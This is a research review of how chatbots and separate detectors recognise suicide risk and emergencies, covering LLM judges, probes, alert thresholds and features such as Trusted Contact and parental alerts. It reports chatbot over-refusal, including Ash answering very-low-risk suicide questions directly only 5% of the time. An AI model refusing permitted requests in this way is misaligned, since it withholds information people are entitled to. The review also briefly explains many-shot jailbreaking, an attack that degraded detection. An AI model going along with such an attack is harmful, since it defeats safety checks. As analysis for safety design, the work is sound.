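The researchers also tested twelve of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. F1 depended on the content of the conversation as well as its length, and it fell most in an adversarial conversation. This conversation apparently used many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a conversation with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. Repeating the task instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy conversations, recovering 89% of the loss, and by a median of 0.08 in the adversarial conversation, recovering only 38%. These medians imply original losses of roughly 0.13 and 0.21.

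The therapy results suggest that the models failed mostly because they stopped following the instructions, not because they couldn't recognise suicidal ideation. An operator using an LLM judge should therefore put the instructions after the conversation, or repeat them there, which takes very little extra computation.

Unlike the bridge example, this study put all the evidence in the inserted statement, so the performance of a detector that read only that statement would not have declined at all. The conversation history, which is essential in the bridge example, made detection harder here. An operator could score both the latest message alone and the whole conversation, and flag the user if either score is high. That should catch more of both kinds of case, but it would also produce the false alarms of both detectors.

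### Risk that builds message by message

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, came closer to the bridge problem. They wrote eight scripts in which a user's suicide risk rises over five messages, and four in which a user becomes very distressed but not suicidal. In July and August 2026 they gave the scripts to ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in three ways: each message alone in a new chat, all the user's messages so far in a new chat, and the messages one by one in a normal conversation.

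A reply counted as an appropriate intervention if it directed the user to suitable real-world help with enough urgency and made no major safety error. Three experts had set the latest acceptable message for intervening in each script. The first three columns of figures cover 24 combinations of chatbot and script, and the last covers 60 replies to the non-suicidal users.

| What the chatbot received | Intervened by third message | Intervened by fifth message | Intervened in time | Wrongly recognised suicide risk |
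|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 4% | 63% | 42% | 12% |
| All user messages in a new chat | 46% | 88% | 88% | 22% |
| Normal conversation | 4% | 54% | 50% | 18% |

The chatbots intervened in time far less often in normal conversation than when the combined prompt gave them the same disclosures. The combined prompt also told them to consider all the information and left out their own earlier replies, so the study can't show which difference helped. Out of eight scripts, Doubao succeeded on seven fewer in normal conversation and Gemini on three fewer, but ChatGPT succeeded on one more.

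These results measure chatbot replies rather than a separate detector, and they come from only eight scripts. They still suggest a simple design for an LLM judge, in which the operator gives it the user's messages in order, without the chatbot's replies, and tells it to consider them together. The operator would have to check the false alarms, which were also most common with the combined prompt. Without the chatbot's replies, the judge would also miss the meaning of answers such as "Sort of" in the landlord example.

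*SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on group chats between real users. It contains 13,312 excerpts from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups related to suicide, sorted into six categories ranging from no risk to suicide attempts and encouragement of suicide. Models recognised most harmless excerpts from the first 30% alone, but they recognised suicide attempts poorly until they had seen most of the conversation.

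This may exaggerate how late the signs appear. The researchers built each excerpt around a suspicious message, adding messages from before and after it, so the first 30% will often have ended before that message. A live detector would also lack the later messages that helped the models classify complete excerpts.

### Risk that the user never states

*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) introduced DeepSuiMind, an early test of unstated risk with more than 1,200 synthetic cases. GPT-4 wrote the cases by combining psychological patterns, such as associating oneself with death, with a distorted way of thinking and a source of stress such as debt. In one case, the speaker compares life to a long film whose ending they may not want to see.

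The researchers gave the cases to eight models and had GPT-4 grade the replies. To pass, a reply had to encourage the user to seek professional or social support, without dismissing their feelings, deepening their distress, offering generic reassurance or promoting reliance on AI. The table gives the share of replies that passed. The middle column shows the results when the instructions hinted that the user might be going through something difficult. The last column shows the results for 309 Reddit posts with explicit suicidal intent.

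| Model | Implicit | Implicit, with hint | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 22% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12% | 34% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31% | 56% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 43% | 44% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 62% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 92% | 93% |

All eight models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The hint helped them all, which suggests that some could respond well but had missed the danger without it. But a failed reply doesn't prove that the model missed the risk, because even a perceptive and sympathetic reply failed if it didn't suggest outside support. Real people wrote the explicit posts and GPT-4 wrote the implicit cases, so the gap between them may partly reflect writing style.

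DeepSuiMind's biggest weakness as a test for detectors is that it has no harmless messages that resemble the risky ones, such as a bored person comparing life to an overlong film. A detector that flagged every gloomy metaphor would do perfectly on these cases but raise too many false alarms to be useful in practice.

Liu and colleagues found that the 2026 chatbots still replied less urgently to their implicit scripts than to their direct ones, after accounting for the level of risk experts assigned. In the Telegram data, 37.6% of the high-risk excerpts contained only implicit signals, such as slang, abbreviations and words that sound like other words. One user wrote "salt" for drugs and "leave" for dying.

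Wang and colleagues masked the suicide-related terms to test how much models relied on particular words, and removed everything except the suspicious message to test how much they relied on context. The table gives F1 averaged over the six categories for five of the models. All five had examples in their prompts, and the last three were also fine-tuned on the Telegram data.

| Model | Full excerpt | Terms masked | Suspicious message only |
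|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GLM4-Z1 9B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The fine-tuned models scored much higher with context, and removing it lowered their scores more than removing the words did. The prompted models gained only about 0.03 from context, and one of them, GLM-5.1, scored slightly higher without it. These results suggest that a model may need training to make good use of the context that Wang and colleagues call essential.

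The Telegram test probably also leaves out some of the hardest cases. The researchers found suspicious messages with a list of 3,508 terms, so a danger sign not on the list would not have led them to an excerpt. Private codes, such as the symbols one user of the mental health chatbot Ash used, are unlikely to be on any list.

### Risk spread over separate chats

If the user in the bridge example mentions losing the job in one chat on Monday and asks about the bridge in a new chat on Thursday, a detector that reads only the current chat can't connect the two. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to solve this with "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified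 time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from ChatGPT's general memory and currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

In the bridge example, a summary might include the lost job and the remark about insurance. ChatGPT could then use that context to interpret Thursday's question and ask about the user's safety before giving a height.

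OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate conversations. The 39% figure is for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT. The 50% improvement probably comes more from new training in using context than from the summaries, which carry information between chats.

OpenAI doesn't give the share of safe responses before or after the change. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%. The starting share can't have been above 67%, because a 50% increase would then take it past 100%. So at least a third of the responses in the long-conversation tests were not the intended safe ones before the update. By the same reasoning, at least 28% fell short in the tests across separate chats. If OpenAI meant percentage points, both minimums would be higher.

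The announcement also omits how many conversations were tested, who judged the responses, and how often the system treated a harmless user as at risk. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't reduce general quality, but it doesn't measure false alarms among users who write crime fiction or study suicide prevention.

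In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an error in a summary can carry over into the user's later chats. If a summary recorded a novelist's plot as the novelist's own plan, an innocent question about a bridge could look like preparation to carry it out.

*It is the journey not the destination*, a clinical viewpoint, argues that people can deteriorate over days or weeks of chatbot use through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people, even when none of the chatbot's replies is overtly unsafe. The text of a user's chats, or a summary of it, may not show this decline, but the times and lengths of the chats might reveal some of it.

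### Does reading the whole conversation give a probe an advantage?

A probe seems well suited to long conversations because its input can carry information from earlier messages. When the user asks about the bridge, the chatbot has already processed those messages, so its activations can reflect the lost job and the insurance. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros relied on the same property when they used the activations of a post's last token to represent the whole post.

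But an operator can give a text classifier the same history. The chatbot's activations are calculated from its input, so they contain no facts about the user that the input lacks. The probe's certain advantage is that it needs less computation, because it uses activations the chatbot has already calculated and processes no extra tokens. In a chat of 100 messages with 100 tokens each, a classifier that reprocesses the whole conversation after every message processes 100 + 200 + … + 10,000 = 505,000 tokens. If it saves its earlier calculations, it processes the 10,000 tokens only once, plus any instructions that the operator repeats.

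Even that advantage disappears when the history is in another chat. The chatbot's activations can't reflect those earlier messages unless the operator adds a safety summary or some other record of them to the current conversation. A text classifier with access to the user's past chats would then have more information than the probe.

A probe also can't separate the suicidal user from the engineering student unless the model's activations differ between them. A separate, stronger language model might still distinguish them by reading the text. The probes that Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested often missed self-harm posts with figurative language, possibly because their small models represented it poorly. The problem can also be in the probe itself. Gemini probes failed on long inputs until researchers changed the probes' training or design.

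*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that depression, anxiety and relationship problems are over-represented in the suicidal examples used to train classifiers, so a model can learn to treat them as enough to indicate suicidal ideation. In a long conversation, a probe with this fault could keep raising its score for every unhappy, unemployed user, yet fail to detect the change in risk when one of them asks the bridge question.

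Some signs suggest that models detect accumulating risk even when they handle it badly. Judd and colleagues found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users sent more signals of suicide risk, contrary to good clinical practice. Its activations must have changed for its replies to change. A probe might be able to detect that change, though the change could reflect the number of alarming words rather than an understanding of the user's situation.

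None of these studies tested a probe on suicide risk that builds over a conversation. To test this, a researcher could run scripts like Liu and colleagues' through an open model and record the scores of a probe and a text classifier after every message. Each script would need a version with all the cues in one message, one with the cues spread over a long chat, and one with the same final question after a harmless history. If the probe's score rose at the third message while the chatbot was still giving generic advice, the probe would be detecting danger that the chatbot's replies did not reflect. If a text classifier given the same messages flagged the user just as early and raised no more false alarms, the probe's only demonstrated advantage would be that it needs less computation.

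## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the response

The best threshold for a crisis detector depends on how rare crises are and how the operator responds to a flag. A helpline banner is a minor nuisance to someone who doesn't need it, while a needless police visit can do lasting harm.

### How rare crises are

The best available estimates are the ones OpenAI published in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Its estimate for messages, the 0.05% used earlier, covers both explicit and implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. OpenAI does not seem to have published newer rates, but *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026. If the rate was still 0.15%, about 1.35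 million of them showed explicit signs each week.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, because cases are so rare that small differences in measurement have a large effect. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if no user were suicidal. The announcement doesn't describe any correction for such errors or give a rate for medical emergencies. Other chatbots may have very different rates, and a mental health app's could easily be many times higher than ChatGPT's.

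The rate for users is higher than the rate for messages, even though the user rate counts only explicit planning or intent. This is probably in part because people in crisis also send many ordinary messages. The difference matters when an operator sets a threshold, because false alarms add up over a user's messages. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages and its errors were independent, it would flag 63% of users who send 100 harmless messages a week at least once that week. Real errors would probably cluster in certain users, such as a crime novelist who might be flagged every day, so fewer users would be affected.

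OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### What a flag is worth at that rate

At OpenAI's estimated rate, a million messages contain about 500 real cases. A detector with a sensitivity of 43% and a false positive rate of 1%, like the best probe in the earlier comparison on high-stakes conversations, would catch 215 of them and raise 9,995 false alarms. If a second detector then checked the flagged messages and kept 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, about 194 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain.

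| | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 215 | 9,995 | 2% | 43% |
| After the second stage | 194 | 100 | 66% | 39% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms and loses only about 21 real cases. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the two detectors' errors are independent. The errors would probably be correlated, because a joke about dying that sets off the first detector may well set off the second. If the second stage kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain and precision would be only 16%.

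The cascade also misses about 306 of the 500 cases, nearly all of them at the first stage. The operator could catch more by lowering the first threshold. If this raised the first detector's sensitivity to 80% and its false positive rate to 10%, the cascade would catch 360 cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Precision would drop to 26%, and the second stage would process about 100,000 messages instead of 10,000.

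False alarms take up human reviewers' time. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 850 hours to check everything the first detector flagged in a million messages, and about 24 hours to check what remained after the second stage.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had sometimes produced content that its safeguards should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI was adjusting its thresholds in response.

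### A threshold for each response

Suppose *p* is the chance that a flag is a real case, *B* is the good a response does for someone in crisis, and *H* is the harm it does to someone who isn't. The response does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or:

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

The table applies this to five responses, from least to most intrusive. The values of *H* and *B* are invented.

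| Response | Harm if needless (*H*) | Good in a crisis (*B*) | Lowest chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful reply | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Helpline banner | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Human review | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Notice to a contact or parent | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| Emergency services | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% |

With these values, the first detector's flags would justify a more careful reply and just barely justify a banner. The flags that also passed the second stage would justify a notice to a contact but not a call to emergency services. Using a single threshold for all five responses would either send police to thousands of people who were fine or withhold a helpline number from people who needed one.

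Precision can be much lower near the threshold than it is overall. Of the 294 flags, 66% are real. If 95% of the 150 highest-scoring flags were real, only about 36% of the other 144 would be, and precision among the lowest-scoring of those could fall well below the 33% needed to notify a contact. An operator should therefore check precision near each threshold as well as overall.

Detectors score how much risk a person expresses, not how likely they are to act soon. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Raising the threshold on an ideation detector is therefore a poor way to decide when to call an ambulance. That decision needs separate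 evidence of imminent danger, such as a method at hand or an overdose already taken.

#### Changing the reply

The mildest response is for the chatbot to answer more carefully. OpenAI describes ChatGPT calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or steering the user towards a safer alternative. The user may never know a detector was involved, so the threshold can be low.

A needlessly cautious chatbot can withhold useful information. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues in which Gemini would not directly answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. Newer models may do better. In tests Anthropic published in December 2025, its Claude Opus 4.5 model refused 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm.

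#### Showing a helpline banner

A small classifier on Anthropic's Claude.ai website scans conversations and triggers a banner with links to helplines. It deliberately flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal ideation. This avoids much of the difficulty of telling a novelist from a user in danger, and a novelist can ignore the banner. Anthropic's support in these moments also includes a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through suicidal thoughts.

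However, a banner may do little for some users. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. They also argue that a chatbot that shows a helpline number and ends the conversation may be abandoning the user. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", connecting the person directly to the next source of help. In research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, warm handoffs were significantly more effective than electronic referrals.

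#### Human review

A reviewer can dismiss a joke that two detectors flagged by mistake, but has to read something the user may have thought was private. Futurism collected angry reactions to OpenAI's August 2025 disclosure that staff review some conversations and may report threats against other people to the police. One public defender worried about what this meant for lawyers' confidentiality. These comments are evidence that some users object strongly, but they don't establish how many do, and they are more about police reports than help for people in crisis.

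#### Calling emergency services

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) again described police referrals only for imminent and credible risks to others. For self-harm, it described crisis resources, encouragement to seek help and notices to parents. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that sent self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support.

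OpenAI has considered an exception for teenagers. When it launched parental alerts in September 2025, it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The worst result of a miss is a death that someone might have prevented. Rhitu Chatterjee's NPR story *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. In a case like this, the chatbot's operator may be the only one who could notice the danger. Nobody can know whether notifying her family would have saved her.

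When a detector misses a user in crisis, the chatbot may still recognise the danger itself and suggest a helpline. A miss therefore matters most when the intended response is one the chatbot can't provide in its reply, such as alerting a friend.

A false alarm can harm the person flagged. Saltz and Leibowicz report concern that people labeled high-risk by others, but no longer in acute distress, may be harmed in the mental health system. An emergency visit poses further dangers to minority groups that face a higher risk of police violence. A correct flag can also lead to harm if the response is too forceful.

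An intrusive response can also harm users the detector never flags. Some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear forced hospital treatment, and they may stop confiding in a chatbot they think will report them. If a fifth of users in crisis stopped mentioning it, the cascade in the example would catch 31% of crises instead of 39%, with no change to either detector.

How often this happens is unknown. Saltz and Leibowicz draw on clinical literature and conversations with experts and people who have been suicidal, but they did not measure how chatbot users react to alerts. School monitoring systems offer some evidence on false alarms, but pupils have far less choice about using them. An operator could learn more by asking flagged users afterwards whether the response was welcome and whether they would still tell the chatbot about such thoughts.

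### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature combines several of these responses. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, May 2026), an adult user can nominate one other adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver. The feature turns on only if that person accepts the invitation within a week.

If an automated system detects signs of a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small, trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the team agrees that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a brief notice by email, text message or in the app.

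The notice gives the general reason for concern, without details or transcripts of the chat, and encourages the contact to check in. The sample notice on OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, also says that the system may have misread the conversation and that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe. The original announcement covered serious concerns about self-harm, but the help page mentions only suicide.

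The help page also says that no reviewer will read the conversation, and the contact will not be notified, unless the user is warned first. This protects users from being reported secretly. But users get the warning even when reviewers later find nothing wrong, so the automated threshold has to be high enough to justify warning the user, even though a person will check the case before the contact is notified. The warning could also prompt some people in danger to remove their contact, which users can do at any time.

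Consent makes a mistaken notice less harmful, since the user has chosen who will receive it and has had a chance to discuss it with them. The delay may matter more, because Saltz and Leibowicz note that a person can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation. By the time the contact reaches the user, the user may already be calmer, or it may be too late. OpenAI says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

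#### A feature that few users may find

An opt-in feature such as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact protects only the people who turn it on. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), Chatterjee reported that she had never seen the feature mentioned in ChatGPT, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague opened a new account and found no mention of it during set-up. When Chatterjee asked ChatGPT about it in voice mode, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after she corrected it.

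OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't yet available in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature in typed conversations when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. If 5% of users in crisis had a contact and the system caught 39% of their crises, it would alert contacts to about 2% of all crises. With so few enrolled, getting more people to enrol would help far more than improving the detector.

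Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the set-up simple but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. She and her colleagues had run focus groups with people in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Participants wanted a way to choose, while thinking clearly, someone to contact when those thoughts became overwhelming.

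These participants had already talked to other people about being suicidal. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone to be more reluctant, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. A user who has told only a chatbot may therefore be among the least likely to nominate a contact.

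### Parental alerts

ChatGPT's alerts for parents began earlier than its trusted contacts feature and need less action from the user in crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) acknowledged that the company might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but said this was better than staying silent. The table compares the two features, using current details from OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* and its page on trusted contacts.

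| | Trusted Contact | Parental alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Adults who nominate a contact | Teenagers who link their account to a parent's |
| When alerts are active | After the contact accepts | By default once accounts are linked |
| What can trigger an alert | Serious concern about suicide | Serious concern about self-harm, or a ban over violent conversations |
| Warning to the user before review | Yes | None described |
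| Human review | Yes, with a target of under an hour | Yes, with no stated target |
| Chat transcripts shared | No | No |

Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent. They also have less choice than adults about who receives an alert, so a false alarm can do more harm if they have a poor relationship with that parent.

OpenAI says it prefers false alarms to silence, which implies a low threshold, but an outside test found very few alerts. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and received no alerts. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit that had advised OpenAI on the original controls. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts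 Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the alert system triggered only twice in 450 test prompts. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended how it links accounts.

Some of the 450 prompts may not have called for an alert, so two alerts don't imply a sensitivity of 0.4%. The lack of alerts for explicit suicidal talk is more worrying, but the cause is unclear. The classifier may have scored the messages too low, the reviewers may have decided that the testers weren't in acute distress, or the account links may not have worked as the testers expected. Lowering the classifier's threshold would fix only the first of these problems. OpenAI could find the cause by tracing the test messages through each stage.

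## What crisis detection in chatbots has shown

An outside tester can see that an alert never arrived, but usually only the operator can tell which stage failed. In a published audit, Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, traced 20,000 real conversations through its safety system. The evidence on larger chatbots comes mostly from simulated users and court filings, and much of it concerns crises that a chatbot or classifier had already detected.

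### The Ash audit

Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot itself, which Slingshot trained on de-identified psychotherapy data, is meant to recognise risk and refer the user to services such as 988. A separate cascade reads the user's messages without access to the chatbot's replies or internal state. An embedding-based classifier designed for high sensitivity first flags possible risk, and an LLM verifier then removes false alarms. If the verifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. The cascade alone controls the banner, so a user who mentions an old suicide attempt may see it while the chatbot continues the conversation as normal.

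*Beyond Simulations*, the audit published in January 2026, sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An LLM judge assessed each one four times for suicidal ideation or self-injury. Two psychologists then reviewed the conversations the judge had flagged but the cascade had not, and a third settled their few disagreements.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
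| Judge runs needed to count as flagged | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, sessions the cascade caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sessions the cascade missed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Misses in which psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed misses in which Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The cascade's sensitivity among the flagged sessions was at most 456 ÷ (456 + 80), or 85%. Nobody reviewed the 456 sessions it caught, and some were probably false alarms. If a quarter of them were, sensitivity would be 81%. The psychologists never saw any crisis that both the judge and the cascade missed, so sensitivity across all 20,000 conversations could be lower.

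The chatbot made up for most of the misses. Both layers failed in only three sessions, all involving self-injury rather than suicidal ideation. The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38% (3 of 800 sessions), but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those sessions. Excluding them raises the rate to 0.56%, which is still low.

In one of the three, the user typed "SH" in the last message, which the psychologists thought could mean self-harm. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, it talked with the user about an urge to self-harm, also without giving a number, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. The audit counts that conversation as a failure, although the user found it helpful, and would count a poor reply that ended with a helpline number as a success.

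The absence of failures in December is weak evidence that Ash had improved, because under the judge's stricter rule the psychologists reviewed only 68 sessions from that month, compared with 276 from September. They did not read December sessions that the judge flagged once or twice.

The audit didn't measure false alarms. A system that showed the banner in every conversation would have scored 100% on it. The sample includes only users who had agreed to let researchers use their data, and four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot. The results support the expectation that crises are more common on a mental health app than on a general chatbot. The judge found signs of suicide risk or self-injury in up to 536 of the 20,000 sessions, or 2.7%.

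The paper's simulated tests give some idea of how caution can make a chatbot less helpful. The tests used Ash's chatbot without the cascade, and GPT-4o graded the answers. On ten prompts about self-harm and suicide from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Ash gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time, compared with 12% to 44% for three GPT-5 models. When the researchers added that the request was for a presentation, Ash's rate rose to 10%. But when asked questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, Ash answered directly only 5% of the time. The GPT-5 models always answered those questions. On slightly riskier ones, including how to help a suicidal friend, Ash answered directly 27% of the time.

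#### A user's private code

One Ash user had explained a personal code to the chatbot. Certain shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts or a self-harm scar, and colours showed the level of danger. Black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". Later the user wrote only in the code. The cascade didn't flag these messages because none explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

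A probe might have detected the danger from the chatbot's activations, but nobody ran one, and its training examples probably wouldn't have included this user's code. As in the earlier bridge example, a text classifier given both the user's explanation and the later messages might have done as well. Because the chatbot had already responded, a flag from either would have added only the banner and closer monitoring of replies.

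### Claude's banner

The banner on Claude.ai also depends on a detector outside the chatbot. This classifier is designed to flag fiction about suicide too. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the company would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does.

ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the local numbers, and the nonprofit Koko provides the safety plan. Neither the helplines nor Koko receives the user's conversations.

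Once a user has seen the banner, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. This spares a novelist from seeing it after every paragraph. But if someone's short story triggers the banner at eight o'clock and the same person discloses a plan to die at nine, the banner won't reappear, and any referral will have to come from Claude's reply.

Anthropic published test results for those replies but did not include the classifier's sensitivity or false positive rate in the same post. The table shows how often three Claude models responded appropriately without Claude.ai's usual standing instructions.

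| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing real conversations begun by older Claude models | 36% | 73% | 91% |

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. In the last test, the new model had to change course in conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. All three models did worse in longer conversations than on single messages, so their replies were least dependable in the chats where the two-hour pause matters.

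### Whether companies use probes for crisis detection

Slingshot and Anthropic describe crisis detectors that analyze text. Google's probes in Gemini are designed to detect misuse. OpenAI's announcements refer to "classifiers" and "automated systems", which could mean either probes or text classifiers.

None of these descriptions mentions a probe for detecting users in crisis. This is weak evidence that no company uses one, because companies disclose little about how their detectors work.

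### ChatGPT Health's crisis banner

ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026, can show a banner that links to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot with 14 written cases of suicidal ideation, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex.

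The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 cases. For the other 10, it didn't appear in any of the 160 responses.

In one scenario, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but never when it also included normal laboratory results. Those results don't make a suicidal patient safer, so a good detector should have ignored them.

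The banner also seemed less reliable for patients in greater danger. Three scenarios described patients with active suicidal ideation and a method in mind, and the banner appeared in only one of the six cases based on them. The study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", as quoted in Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). Fourteen cases are too few to establish that pattern firmly, but the effect of the laboratory results is much harder to attribute to chance.

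The researchers couldn't see how the banner's detector works. The extra text may have diluted its score, as averaging did in the earlier pooling example, or the results may have made the message look like a routine medical question. A developer can test for both problems by adding irrelevant medical details to clear disclosures and checking whether the detector still flags them.

#### Medical emergencies

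The main part of the study tested how urgently ChatGPT Health told people to seek care. The study doesn't describe a separate detector for medical emergencies, and these results don't measure one.

Two of the conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), needed immediate emergency care. In 33 of 64 responses about them (52%), ChatGPT Health instead advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made this mistake in 28 of 32 responses about asthma and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis, but in none of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection.

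In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified mildly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but concluded that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. A detector that checked only whether the chatbot had identified a warning sign would have passed this response.

Adding a statement that friends or family had played down the symptoms also affected the advice, raising the share of changed recommendations in borderline cases from 3% to 13%. Slightly more than half of the changes across both conditions were towards less urgent care. Real users may well repeat such reassurance or play down the symptoms themselves.

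The 52% figure may depend heavily on the test's format. The prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, restricted it to the information in the message, and discouraged it from asking questions. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) gave five other models an asthma case with and without the four-letter format. The table shows how many of 25 runs recommended emergency care.

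| Model | Had to choose a letter | Could answer freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

In this case, the format clearly changed three models' advice. But when the researchers used the original study's exact asthma and ketoacidosis prompts, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care all 32 times and Claude Opus 4.6 only 16 times. A model can do well on one test version and badly on another, and neither result is a good estimate of how it would advise a real patient.

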